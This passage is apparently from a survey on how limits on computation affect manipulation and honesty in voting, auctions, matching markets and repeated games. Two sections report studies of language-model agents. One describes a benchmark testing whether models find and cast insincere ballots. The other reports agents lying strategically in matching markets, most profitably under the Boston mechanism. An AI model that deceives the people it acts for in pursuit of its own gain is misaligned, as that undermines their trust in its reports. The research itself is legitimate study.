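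Friedgut and colleagues also raise the possibility that a small fraction of voters can manipulate efficiently while most cannot. That would offer some assurance about a particular voter but much less protection for the result, since one successful manipulator is enough to change it.

### Making the rule harder

Designers can respond by combining voting rules. Walsh describes one combination that uses two rounds of Borda to remove the weakest candidates, then the single transferable vote to choose among the rest. Many such hybrids are NP-hard to manipulate. Adding a preliminary round of head-to-head contests makes even plurality NP-hard to manipulate, or PSPACE-hard if officials schedule the contests while votes are still coming in. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder still.

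None of this prevents exhaustive search when there are few candidates. If eight candidates stand and officials draw the pairings at random after the vote, there are 40,320 possible rankings and 105 ways to pair the candidates. A voter who knows the other ballots can therefore work out her exact chances under every ranking with about 4.2 million counts, which a laptop can easily do. The random draw may still discourage her, because a false ballot that helps under one pairing can backfire under another. This lowers her expected gain from lying, and would do so even if she had unlimited computing power.

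### Voters who don't know the other ballots

Real voters seldom know all the other ballots, and this uncertainty can make an easy manipulation problem hard. Defenders can therefore argue that manipulation is harder in practice than these attacks suggest.

An uncertain voter can, however, estimate her candidate's chances by sampling. Procaccia and Rosenschein analysed a method that draws n³ imaginary elections from the voter's beliefs, where n is the number of voters, and counts how often her candidate wins. With ten voters and five candidates, she would need 1,000 samples for each of the 120 rankings she could submit, or 120,000 counts. The estimate is unreliable only when the true chance is very close to the threshold she cares about. Their claim that the method works against every voting rule depends on an unproved conjecture about junta distributions. The voter also needs beliefs definite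 enough to sample from.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested whether a learner could manage with only the sort of information a poll provides. They trained over 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates, meaning how much she valued each of them, and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

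- how many voters put each candidate first
- the order of the candidates by first-place votes
- the margin in every head-to-head contest
- the winner of every head-to-head contest
- the head-to-head margins ranked by size, without the actual numbers
- who would win if everyone voted sincerely

The network then chose a ranking to submit. It had learned from examples in which a computer with full information had marked the best rankings. Holliday and colleagues measured the voter's average gain over sincere voting, as a fraction of the difference in value between her favourite and least favourite candidates. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot and always chose the best ranking.

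They used eight voting methods, including Plurality, Borda, Minimax (also called maximin) and Instant Runoff (the single transferable vote for one winner). Black's method elects the candidate who beats all the others head to head, or the Borda winner if no one does. Nanson's method repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. The head-to-head results can contain cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Split Cycle discards the narrowest win in each cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten. Stable Voting refines Split Cycle to produce fewer ties.

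When voters' utilities were uniformly random, large enough networks learned to manipulate all eight methods profitably when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. Adding the margins made little difference, except under Borda and Black's method. First-place counts were much less useful. With six candidates, they were enough to manipulate plurality but hardly any other method.

Borda was highly manipulable, and small networks could learn to exploit it. Exploiting Stable Voting required larger networks and gained the manipulator less. Its manipulability also depended heavily on whether the number of voters was odd or even. It was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because an even number allows ties in head-to-head contests that a single ballot might break.

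Instant Runoff resisted manipulation by the networks well, even though an ideal manipulator could gain more under it than under several other methods. Holliday and colleagues do not identify the cause, but it may be that none of the six kinds of information shows how votes would transfer between candidates after each elimination. Even so, networks given only the sincere winner obtained 30% to 40% of the ideal manipulator's gain.

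NP-hardness probably doesn't explain why neural networks fail to manipulate some six-candidate elections, because six candidates allow only 720 rankings. Nanson's method is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned to manipulate it profitably in two models, one with uniformly random utilities and one in which voters' rankings tended to resemble one another. A third model placed voters and candidates at random on a two-dimensional map and had voters prefer nearby candidates. In that model, even the best networks could not profit under Nanson, Minimax or Split Cycle. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable methods overall across the three models, although a single voter with full information can manipulate Minimax efficiently.

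The experiment cannot show how much of this resistance comes from missing information and how much from the difficulty of using it, because the ideal manipulator had both full information and unlimited computation. The distinction matters to the argument that limited computation keeps voters honest, since a voter with more computing power could overcome the difficulty but not necessarily the lack of information. There is some sign that manipulation gets harder in larger elections, as the networks captured a shrinking share of the ideal gain when the number of candidates rose from three to six. Six was the limit of the method, which needs a separate output for every possible ranking.

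### Language models as voters

A language model can read the rules of an election and reason about them without training in voting. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether such a model can find a false ballot that gets a better outcome than an honest one, and whether it will cast that ballot. They found no earlier peer-reviewed study that measured this. Their paper describes the test and gives baseline scores for simple strategies, but it reports no results from language models.

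In each election, the model receives its assigned preferences, the other four voters' ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. A separate program tries every possible ballot and records which ones would give the model a better result. The 600 elections cover plurality, Borda, approval voting, Copeland and the single transferable vote, with three, four or five candidates. In exactly half of them, the model can get a better result by casting a false ballot, and the best false ballot raises the winner by an average of 1.26 places in the model's ranking.

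The other half of the elections test whether a model votes insincerely when it has nothing to gain. A voter who picks ballots at random votes insincerely 93% of the time. Without these elections, a model that often voted insincerely without reason could look like a skilled strategist.

Each election has four prompts. The first tells the model to vote according to its true preferences, and the second tells it to get the best winner it can. The third reminds it that honest voting is important for collective decisions, and the fourth tells it that it is an expert in computational social choice. If a model manipulates successfully under the second prompt but votes sincerely under the third, inability cannot explain its honesty.

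A poor score would be harder to interpret, because the design limits each response to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), too few to write out a check of 120 rankings. A model that failed under that limit might succeed with more room to reason. If it could also run code, it could do the same exhaustive search as the scoring program.

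## False reports in auctions and matching markets

An auctioneer, unlike the designer of an election, can charge each bidder an amount that cancels out any gain from a false report. G is then never positive, so honesty does not depend on limits to the bidders' computation. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that participants may rank outcomes in any order, whereas every bidder would rather pay less. However, working out the right charges can take more computation than the auctioneer has.

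### An auction that rewards honest bids

The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves or VCG auction, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Suppose a government is selling two radio licences, one for the north of the country and one for the south. A national firm values the pair at $10 million and has no use for just one. A northern firm values the north licence at $7 million, and a southern firm values the south licence at $6 million. The auction has three steps:

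1. Each bidder reports what the licences are worth to it.
2. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value.
3. Each bidder pays the loss that its presence causes the others. This is the highest total value they could have had without it, minus the value they actually get.

The two regional firms win, because their total of 13 beats the national firm's 10. Without the northern firm, the other firms' best total would have been 10. With it, they get 6, so the northern firm pays 4. The southern firm pays 10 − 7 = 3.

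The northern firm's profit is 7 − 4 = 3, which is also the total value of the allocation, 13, minus 10. Every bidder's profit has this form. If the auctioneer chooses allocation x, bidder i's profit is

vᵢ(x) + Σ wⱼ(x) − hᵢ

Here vᵢ(x) is the true value of x to bidder i, the sum adds the values that the other bidders reported for x, and hᵢ is the best total they could have had without bidder i. Bidder i cannot affect hᵢ. If it reports honestly, the auctioneer maximizes the rest of the formula, so bidder i cannot do better with a false report. The northern firm would pay 4 whatever value it reported above 4, and if it reported less than 4, it would lose a licence it wanted at that price.

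### When the auctioneer takes a shortcut

Step 2 is NP-hard when bidders can bid on bundles. Nisan and Ronen (2011) report in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that, for m items, even guaranteeing a total within a factor slightly smaller than √m of the best one is NP-hard. An auctioneer with many items may therefore use a fast approximation, such as a greedy rule that accepts the highest bid, then the next highest that doesn't conflict with those already accepted, and so on. The auctioneer can still calculate payments with the VCG formula, using the greedy rule in place of exact optimization.

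If the three firms bid honestly, the greedy rule accepts the national firm's bid of 10 and rejects the other two. The northern firm can do better by claiming that its licence is worth 11. The rule then accepts its bid first and the southern firm's next, and the northern firm pays 10 − 6 = 4 for a licence worth 7, making a profit of 3. The national firm has a reason to lie too. If all three bid honestly, it must pay 13 for licences worth 10, because the rule would have accepted the other two bids in its absence and they total 13, so it would do better to bid nothing.

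Both lies raise the total value from 10 to 13. Under VCG payments, a bidder's profit still rises and falls with the total value, so a lie helps the bidder only if it leads the algorithm to an allocation with a higher total, counting the bidder's own true value and the others' reported values. But bidders who each try to correct the algorithm can make the result worse. Nisan and Ronen imagine a single-item auction with a faulty algorithm that picks the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore like to bid just below Bob, who would then like to bid below her, and so on. No bid is best whatever the others do, and Carol may end up winning even though she values the item least.

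A better approximation would not solve the problem. Nisan and Ronen call an auction reasonable if a bidder always gets an item that nobody else wants. They proved that a VCG-based auction cannot be both truthful and reasonable unless its algorithm always finds the allocation with the highest total value. For the auction to be truthful, the algorithm must pick the best of the allocations it can produce, apart from some cases involving ties. An algorithm that does this but is not fully optimal must therefore have some allocation it never produces. If each bidder wants only its share of that allocation, no two bidders want the same item, yet at least one fails to get an item that only it wants.

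For example, the government could run a quick and truthful auction by selling both licences as a single bundle to the highest bidder. But if the national firm stays away, the northern firm wins both licences, and the south licence goes unused even though the southern firm wants it. An auctioneer who uses VCG payments and cannot optimize exactly must accept either results like this or an auction in which bidders sometimes gain by lying. Nisan and Ronen left open whether the theorem still holds when there is a limit on bidders' values or when the algorithm makes random choices.

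### Honest as far as the bidder can tell

Bidders lie to a VCG-based auction only to improve its result, so Nisan and Ronen proposed letting them suggest improvements openly. In their "second chance" mechanism, each bidder submits its values along with an appeal, a short program that reads everyone's reports and suggests a different set to feed into the algorithm. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggested set, then picks the allocation that is best according to the original reports.

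The northern firm can now report its true value of 7 and submit an appeal asking the auctioneer to try treating its bid as 11. The auctioneer finds allocations with total values of 10 and 13 and chooses the second. If the payments work as before, the firm makes the same profit of 3 as it did by lying, but with less risk. Suppose the south licence had been worth only 2 to the southern firm. The lie would then have won the northern firm a licence worth 7 at a price of 10 − 2 = 8. With the appeal, the auctioneer compares 10 with 9 and leaves the licences with the national firm.

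This mechanism is not strategy-proof, so Nisan and Ronen defined a weaker standard, feasible truthfulness. An honest action meets it if the bidder knows of no situation in which a different action would serve the bidder better. They proved that such an action exists if the bidder looks for useful lies only by studying how the algorithm responds to reports, and if the time limit on appeals is long enough to run that search. The bidder can then put the search into its appeal, which tests any lie it finds and uses it only if it helps.

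Feasible truthfulness depends on what a bidder knows, but a bidder who gets better at finding tricks doesn't necessarily undermine it. The bidder can put each new trick into an appeal, which improves the allocation, and still report honestly. The guarantee fails if the search for tricks takes longer than the time limit. It can also fail if a bidder can predict the other bidders' appeals well enough to find a lie that makes them work better. Nisan and Ronen thought this unlikely because the range of possible appeals is huge and has no apparent structure, but they did not know whether bidders would have such knowledge in practice. They also looked for natural limits on computation that would make honesty an equilibrium in the usual sense, and did not find any.

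### Auctions in which a profitable lie is hard to find

Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, followed the voting theorists instead and asked only that a profitable lie be NP-hard to find. They proved that this holds for any fast allocation algorithm that meets two mild conditions, even if the bidder knows everyone else's values. The algorithm must accept any bid it can add without removing another, and the total value of the bids it accepts must be at least as large as the largest single bid. Any fast algorithm can meet both with a little extra computation and no loss of value.

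Their proof shows that finding a profitable lie can be as hard as the auctioneer's own problem of finding a better allocation. Suppose the algorithm has found an allocation worth x, and the question is whether one worth a larger amount, K, exists. The proof adds a newcomer who values all the items together at just under K, and attaches to each existing bid an extra item that nobody else wants. An honest newcomer wins all the original items, pays x and makes a profit of just under K − x. If an allocation worth K exists, the newcomer can earn slightly more by giving up those items and bidding instead on the extra items attached to the bids that conflict with that allocation. This blocks the conflicting bids, so the algorithm finds the allocation worth K, and the payment formula awards the newcomer K − x for the improvement. But to know which bids to block, the newcomer must already have found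 the allocation that the auctioneer missed.

The greedy rule in the licence auction meets both conditions, so the theorem applies, yet the northern firm could find its lie without a computer. Sanghvi and Parkes acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the worst case and is much weaker than strategy-proofness. They would have preferred to prove that honest bidding is the best strategy for every bidder limited to polynomial-time computation.

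In auctions, unlike in voting, whether a bidder can gain by lying depends on its computing power relative to the auctioneer's. A bidder gains by finding an improvement that the auctioneer missed. If computing becomes cheaper for both, the auctioneer can solve larger auctions exactly, where the bidder gains nothing from this kind of lie.

Exact optimization does not, however, protect an auction from bidders who use false names. Suppose a second national firm values the pair of licences at 8, and its only rival bids 10 for the pair. The firm would lose a VCG auction if it bid honestly, but it can set up two shell companies, one bidding 11 for the north licence and the other 11 for the south. The other bidders' winning bids total 11 with or without the northern shell, so that shell pays nothing. The same is true of the southern shell, so the firm gets both licences free.

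Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved that no combinatorial auction that always maximizes total value can prevent bidders from profiting by using false names. Sanghvi and Parkes proved that finding a profitable set of false names is NP-hard, even with only two real bidders. But the shell-company trick is still easy to find, and their proof assumes that the auctioneer solves the NP-hard allocation problem exactly. If the auctioneer uses an approximate algorithm instead, a bidder could use some false names to create an inefficient allocation and another to collect a payment for correcting it.

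### Mechanisms that benefit when people fail to lie

Sanghvi and Parkes assume that a bidder who can't find a profitable lie will tell the truth. If they are right, a designer may do better with a mechanism that bidders could manipulate than with a truthful one, despite the revelation principle.

Suppose a charity can give each applicant a full or a half grant but cannot check how needy anyone is. Half the applicants are needy, half are comfortable, and all want a full grant. Allowing for what the money could do elsewhere, a full grant does 10 units of good for a needy applicant and 5 for a comfortable one, while a half grant does 4 for a needy applicant and 6 for a comfortable one. Without payments or lotteries, a truthful mechanism must give everyone the same grant, since otherwise every applicant would give whichever answer earned the full one. The best truthful mechanism gives everyone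 a full grant, which does an average of 7.5 units of good per applicant.

Suppose the charity asks applicants about their needs and gives a half grant to those who say they are comfortable. If every comfortable applicant lies, everyone gets a full grant and the average is still 7.5, but it rises to 8 if they all tell the truth. The manipulable mechanism does at least as well as the truthful one, and its average rises with each comfortable applicant who does not lie.

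Anyone could find the lie in this example. In *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004), Conitzer and Sandholm constructed cases in which finding a profitable lie is NP-hard. In these cases, the designer would also have to solve an NP-hard problem to run the best truthful mechanism. Their alternative mechanism requires little computation from the designer and leaves the hard problem to a participant. The result is as good as under the best truthful mechanism if the participant solves the problem, and strictly better if she misses a profitable lie and so tells the truth.

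This kind of protection is unusually robust to increases in participants' computing power. Once they can find every profitable lie, the designer loses the extra benefit but does no worse than with the best truthful mechanism. But this assumes people are honest whenever they can't find a profitable lie, and they may instead submit a false report that they wrongly expect to help. If some needy applicants misunderstood the charity's rule and claimed to be comfortable, each would get a half grant worth 4 instead of a full grant worth 10, and the average could fall below 7.5.

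### Bidders who do not know their own values

All of this assumes that bidders know what the items are worth to them. Even then, reporting a value for every bundle can be a burden, since twenty items form more than a million bundles. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that asking questions in several steps can sometimes reduce the communication and computation required from exponential to linear.

Working out a value can be harder than reporting it. Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* gives the example of a trucking company bidding for an extra delivery job. To find out what the job would cost, the company must plan its routes with the job and without it, and both are NP-hard problems. It may have to settle for approximate answers, and so may bid the wrong amount without meaning to deceive anyone.

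Costly calculation also gives a bidder a reason to investigate its rivals, even in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a job is worth either 12 or nothing to a company, with equal probability, and that finding out costs 1. A rival values the job at either 20 or 4, also with equal probability, and the company can find out which for 0.1.

- If the company bids its average value of 6 without investigating, its expected profit is 1.
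- If it works out its own value first, its expected profit is also 1.
- If it investigates the rival first, and works out its own value only if the rival's is 4, its expected profit is 1.4.

Larson and Sandholm call this strategic deliberation. They proved that no mechanism that asks only about values can have all four of these properties in every case:

- It does not do the bidders' calculations for them.
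- Bidders have no reason to calculate one another's values.
- Bidders have no reason to send a report that rules out the value they have actually calculated.
- Each bidder can affect the outcome.

The revelation principle still holds formally, because bidders could give the auctioneer their algorithms, data and computing costs and let it do all the computing. Larson and Sandholm consider this impractical.

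Honest conduct is hard in this case, and more computing power can make it easier. If the trucking company could work out its own value for free, it would expect a profit of 2 from doing so and would no longer have a reason to investigate its rival.

### Limiting what a lie can gain

A designer can also try to keep G small, so that it matters less how easily participants can find a lie. One measure of G is the incentive ratio, which is the most a participant can get by lying divided by what she would get by being honest, in the worst case.

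Researchers have calculated this ratio for Fisher markets, in which buyers have fixed budgets and no other use for their money. The buyers report their preferences, and a market maker sets prices at which every good sells and each buyer spends her money where she gets the most for it. Suppose two buyers each have a budget of 1, and the market has one divisible unit each of goods A and B. Buyer 1 values each good at 1, and buyer 2 wants only A. If both are honest, each good costs 1, buyer 2 gets all of A, and buyer 1 gets all of B, which is worth 1 to her.

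If buyer 1 claims to value A nine times as much as B, the prices become 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B. She buys all of B for 0.2 and spends the remaining 0.8 on 44% of A, for a total value of 1.44. By exaggerating further, she can get close to 1.5 but not above it. Ning Chen, Xiaotie Deng and colleagues proved in 2012 that lying can never more than double the value a buyer gets if her value rises in proportion to the quantity of each good, as in this example. For buyers who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good, lying can multiply the value they get by at most about 1.445.

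These limits hold however much computing power a buyer has. But a buyer who might gain 44% still has a strong reason to lie.

In large markets, the gain from a false report can become very small. Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical items at a single price, equal to the highest losing bid. One bidder values each item at $10, and another wants only one and values it at $9. If the first bidder is honest, she wins both at $9 each, for a profit of $2. If she pretends to want only one, each bidder wins an item, there is no losing bid, and the price is zero. Her profit is then $10. Now suppose there are 1,000 items and 2,000 bids spread evenly between zero and $10. If she withdraws one of her two bids, the price falls by only about half a cent, which is roughly the most she can save on her other item.

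Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish call a mechanism strategy-proof in the large if the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows. They assume that a participant does not know exactly what the others will report and treats their reports as independent random draws from a distribution that gives every possible report some chance. In a large market that meets these conditions, even a participant with unlimited computing power gains very little by lying. But the guarantee does not cover a group of bidders acting together, or one bidder with thousands of false names, because either can control a large share of the reports even in a large market.

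Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, analyse games in which players choose programs and computation reduces their payoffs. If a player could gain at most ε by changing strategy, a penalty slightly larger than ε for the change makes it unprofitable. They suggest that such a penalty is realistic when a designer publishes the recommended program for free and players would have to work to write an alternative. The penalty no longer deters players once someone else publishes a better alternative.

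### Who loses when some participants are better at lying

School-choice systems usually cannot use payments. In the Boston mechanism, which Boston's public schools used until 2005, each student submits a ranking of schools. Each school first considers the students who ranked it first and permanently admits them in order of priority until it is full. Rejected students then apply to their second choices, which may have no places left.

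Suppose that three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each, and that Ana, Ben and Carla all prefer X to Y and Y to Z. Carla has the highest priority at X, and Ana has priority over Ben at Y. If all three are honest, Carla gets X, Ana gets Y and Ben gets Z. But if Ben ranks Y first, he gets the place there in the first round. Ana, who honestly ranked X first, finds Y full and ends up at Z. Ben's lie works only because Ana does not make the same calculation, since she would have kept her place at Y if she had also ranked it first.

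Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed this imbalance in 2008. In their model of the Boston mechanism, some students always report honestly, while others choose the best report given what everyone else does. The equilibrium assignments are the same as if the honest students had lost their priority to the strategic ones at every school except their first choice. Deferred acceptance, by contrast, is strategy-proof for students. Schools hold applicants provisionally and can replace them with later applicants who have higher priority. In the equilibrium that is best for them, strategic students do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance.

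If manipulation is too difficult for only some families, the difficulty therefore doesn't protect honest families, and may leave them worse off than if everyone could manipulate. Families also don't need much skill to overcome it. Pathak and Sönmez describe a Boston parents' group that met to share advice on ranking schools, so a new member could learn a strategy without working it out alone.

A larger district does not solve the problem either. Suppose each of the three schools has room for a third of the students, everyone has the same preferences as before, and lotteries decide who gets in. If X is worth 10, Y is worth 9 and Z is worth nothing, an honest student can expect 6.3. A student who ranks Y first while everyone else is honest is certain to get Y, so she gains about 2.7, whether the district has 300 students or 300,000.

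### Language models in matching markets

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, June 2026) tested whether language models would find such lies. In each market, five agents acting as job seekers, school applicants or parents choosing a nursery each submitted a ranking of five possible partners. Every agent knew the rules and everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation easiest. The researchers used two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five sets of preferences, and ran each combination 100 times.

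They compared five mechanisms, including the Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance. A third, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA), corrects a weakness of deferred acceptance, in which an applicant may hold a place temporarily, causing the school to reject someone else, and then lose it. EADA removes that school from the applicant's list and runs the procedure again. This can give applicants better places, but it sometimes makes lying profitable. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order, so lying never helps.

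The table shows how often participants reported honestly. The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA come from the two sets of preferences that Hoshino and colleagues compared directly with an earlier experiment on people. The human figures for random serial dictatorship come from studies with different instructions, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Mechanism | Can lying help? | People | Language models |
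|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 40–60% | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | About 55% | 95% |
| EADA | Sometimes | About 70% | 87% |

People often lied when lying could not help them, and were more honest under EADA, where lying can sometimes help. The models were more honest than people under all three mechanisms and, as theory predicts, more honest under deferred acceptance than under EADA. But under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof mechanism in which applicants trade their priorities, Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under EADA. The models also lied somewhat more often as job seekers than as students or parents, although the underlying problem was the same.

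Under the Boston mechanism, the models lied much more often, and most of the agents that lied got better partners than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, only a few of the agents that lied did better, and many did worse, even when the preferences made a profitable lie possible. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether these agents had misunderstood the rules or reasoned too elaborately about them. Their comparison also does not isolate the effect of each agent's own lie, because other agents in the same market may have lied too.

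The Boston results suggest that these models can manipulate a mechanism when the profitable lie is simple. The failures under EADA are only weak evidence of a lasting computational barrier, because GPT-5.2 could not run code and had its extended reasoning turned off. With only five possible partners, an agent that could run code could try every ranking.

The models' honesty may not have come from calculation either. Some agents' reasoning included the names of mechanisms and their dominant strategies, although the prompts contained neither. These agents may have been recalling published advice that honesty is the best strategy under these rules. A model could recall published advice on manipulating a mechanism with just as little computation.

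## Repeated games between players with limited memory

A false report in an election or an auction benefits the liar immediately. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for an earlier betrayal, so a player who wants to cheat has to choose the right moment. Game theorists have worked out how much memory a player may need to do this.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

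Suppose the players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Both defect in round 100 because there are no later rounds to affect. Their choices in round 99 can't change what happens in round 100, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two rational players therefore get 100 points each, although they could have had 300. In equilibrium, players with unlimited memory defect in every round of any game whose length they both know.

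### Counting to the last round

An automaton is a simple machine that can play such a game. It has a fixed set of internal states, one of which is its starting state. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for each possible move by the opponent. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, measures the complexity of a strategy by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. Some familiar strategies are very small:

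- Always cooperating takes one state.
- Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, takes two.
- Cooperating until the opponent defects, then defecting for three rounds before cooperating again, takes four.

The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. This earns 301 points instead of 300, but a machine needs 100 states to do it. The opponent cooperates in every round, so only the machine's state can distinguish round 100 from earlier rounds. A machine with 99 states or fewer must repeat a state by round 100, and from then on it loops. Its state in round 100 is therefore one it has already been in, so if it defects in round 100, it also defected earlier.

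*Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, points out that both players can use tit for tat in equilibrium if each player's machine must have at least two states but fewer than the number of rounds. Such a machine cannot count the rounds and defect only in the last one, and a player who defects earlier loses more than it gains, because tit for tat retaliates.

### From cooperation to honesty

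These results are about whether players keep cooperating, and they don't bear directly on whether agents tell the truth, because the players make no statements. In an equilibrium, each player's plan is also a best reply to the plan the other actually follows, so neither is mistaken about how the other plays.

These results are about honesty only if we add a promise to the game. Suppose each player tells the other before the first round that she will cooperate throughout, and the other believes her. Her promise is a lie if she has already chosen a machine that counts to 100 and then defects, but she can't carry out that lie if her machine is too small to count that far.

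This reading has two weaknesses. A player who has worked out the equilibrium has no reason to rely on the promise. And an automaton cannot change its plan, so the model leaves out anyone who promises sincerely and changes her mind in round 99.

### How machines that can count still cooperate

Tit for tat stops being an equilibrium once both machines are large enough to count the rounds, but other forms of cooperation can survive, as Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let T be the number of rounds. For every positive whole number k, once T is large enough, if the limits on both machines' sizes lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff is within 1/k of the cooperative payoff, here 3 points a round.

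For example, if k = 3 and T = 1,000, the limits could be anywhere from ten to a billion states, and each player would average at least 2⅔ points. This assumes that 1,000 rounds is enough, since the theorem guarantees only that some sufficient number exists.

Yannakakis and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality*, proved related results. The Illinois slides outline their method, which fills up the memory that a player might otherwise use for counting:

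1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a random sequence of moves, called her business card.
2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in points that the cards caused.
3. The players cooperate for a set number of rounds. Each then plays a sequence that combines the two cards, which proves that she still remembers the other's card. They repeat this step until the game ends.

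If either player departs from the pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game.

Suppose each card has ten moves, so there are 1,024 possible cards, and step 3 takes 100 rounds each time. A player can build her own card into her machine, but she needs a separate state for each combination of the other player's card and her place in the 100-round cycle, which is about 102,000 states. In a game of about 10,000 rounds, defecting only at the end would also require her to know which of the 100 cycles she was in, which could take a hundred times as many states.

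If her limit is 102,000 states, she could make room to count the cycles for one card by no longer handling about 99 others. She would gain about a point if she met that card, but lose about two points a round for nearly the whole game if she met any of the 99. Cheating would therefore lower her average score, even though her machine has ten times as many states as there are rounds.

Neyman's survey gives a more general theorem for two-player games. The smaller machine's size must grow without limit but remain subexponential in T, meaning that its logarithm divided by T tends to zero. The larger machine can be any size. Some achievable outcome must also give each player strictly more than the worst payoff the other can force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that worst payoff is 1 point, and mutual cooperation gives both players more. Under these conditions, equilibria come arbitrarily close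 to every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least their worst payoff. A later paper by Neyman, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, likewise requires only one of the two sizes to be subexponential.

Limited memory therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. The equilibria also include mutual defection in every round, and some in which one player averages almost 3.67 points while the other gets barely more than 1. An average close to 3 doesn't rule out a betrayal at the end either, since a defection in the last of 1,000 rounds adds only a thousandth of a point to the defector's average. These models give every round the same stakes, so a business partner who can run off with all the money in the last round is much more dangerous than that average suggests.

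### The exponential threshold

The business cards also help explain why the machines' number of states must be subexponential. Using up s states takes a card of roughly log₂ s moves. In a game of 1,000 rounds, using up a million states takes a card of at most about 20 moves, so steps 1 and 2 last no more than 40 rounds, or 4% of the game. Using up 2⁵⁰⁰ states would take a card of about 500 moves, so these two steps would fill the entire game.

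At the other extreme, Neyman shows that for every game there is a constant c such that, if every machine may have at least exp(cT) states, the equilibria are exactly those of players with no limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect in every round. The limit has no effect because a machine with a separate state for every possible sequence of the opponent's moves can carry out any plan. For 100 rounds, 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states are enough, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

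A computer needs little memory to have that many states, because b bits give it 2ᵇ possible states. A hundred bits provide 2¹⁰⁰ states, and counting to 100 takes only seven bits. For a game of 1,000 rounds, the threshold is about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

The comparison is inexact because a computer also needs a program, and most tables with 2¹⁰⁰ entries have no short program that generates them. But limiting program length leads to a similar threshold. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, by Lijie Chen, Pingzhong Tang and Ruosong Wang, cites a 2005 result by Lacôte on finitely repeated games. Players can sustain cooperation if and only if the length of the shortest program that can carry out one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

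So a limit of one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, would guarantee cooperative equilibria only in games of many billions of rounds. Few dealings between people or computers last that long. The theorems hold even if only one player's memory is limited, so cooperation could still be possible in shorter games if one player had very little memory. But the other player could then count the rounds and defect at the end.

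### Stronger machines in games of pure conflict

Players cooperate in these equilibria because each can punish the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a one-state machine can punish by always defecting. In other games, the punisher must hold down an opponent's payoff while she tries to predict the punisher's moves, so how well this works depends on whether a larger machine can predict a smaller one.

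Neyman traces his interest in this question partly to the mathematician Alan Hoffman. In the early 1950s, engineers were playing tic-tac-toe on SEAC, an early computer, and Hoffman wondered what game theorists would think of a fair game that becomes unfair when programs limit the players.

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) found that a machine needs vastly more states than its opponent to gain a lasting advantage. His theorem covers infinitely repeated zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The weaker player's machine has n states and the stronger player's has Q(n), which is at least n. If ln Q(n) divided by n tends to zero as n grows, the average payoff under best play tends to what it would be in a single round between unlimited players. A machine with n² or even n¹⁰⁰ states therefore gains nothing in the limit.

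The weaker player defends herself by randomizing. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The weaker player can choose 1,000 moves by flipping a coin, then use a 1,000-state machine to repeat them forever. The state of the opponent's machine at the start of each repetition determines how it will respond to the next 1,000 moves. From any one state, the chance that it predicts at least 60% of a random sequence correctly is at most about 2 in a billion. Even if the opponent's machine has a million states, the chance that any of them does this well is at most about 0.2%.

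An exponentially larger machine can do far better. Neyman shows that in matching pennies against a machine with n states, a machine with more than exp(Kn) states, where K is any constant above ln 2, wins almost every round in the limit. It can test guesses about the weaker machine until one is right, then play the best reply from then on. Again, the advantage looks much smaller in bits, because storing any sequence of 1,000 coin flips takes at least 2^1000 states but only 125 bytes.

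The weaker player would do better to flip a coin again in every round. Neyman notes that if machines can randomize as they play, a machine with only one state can hold an opponent to her minimum payoff. That defence works even if the opponent has unlimited memory, so it does not depend on limits on computation.

### A price on memory

All these theorems assume a hard limit on memory. If players can instead use as much memory as they like, but some uses reduce their payoffs, the results depend on which uses do so.

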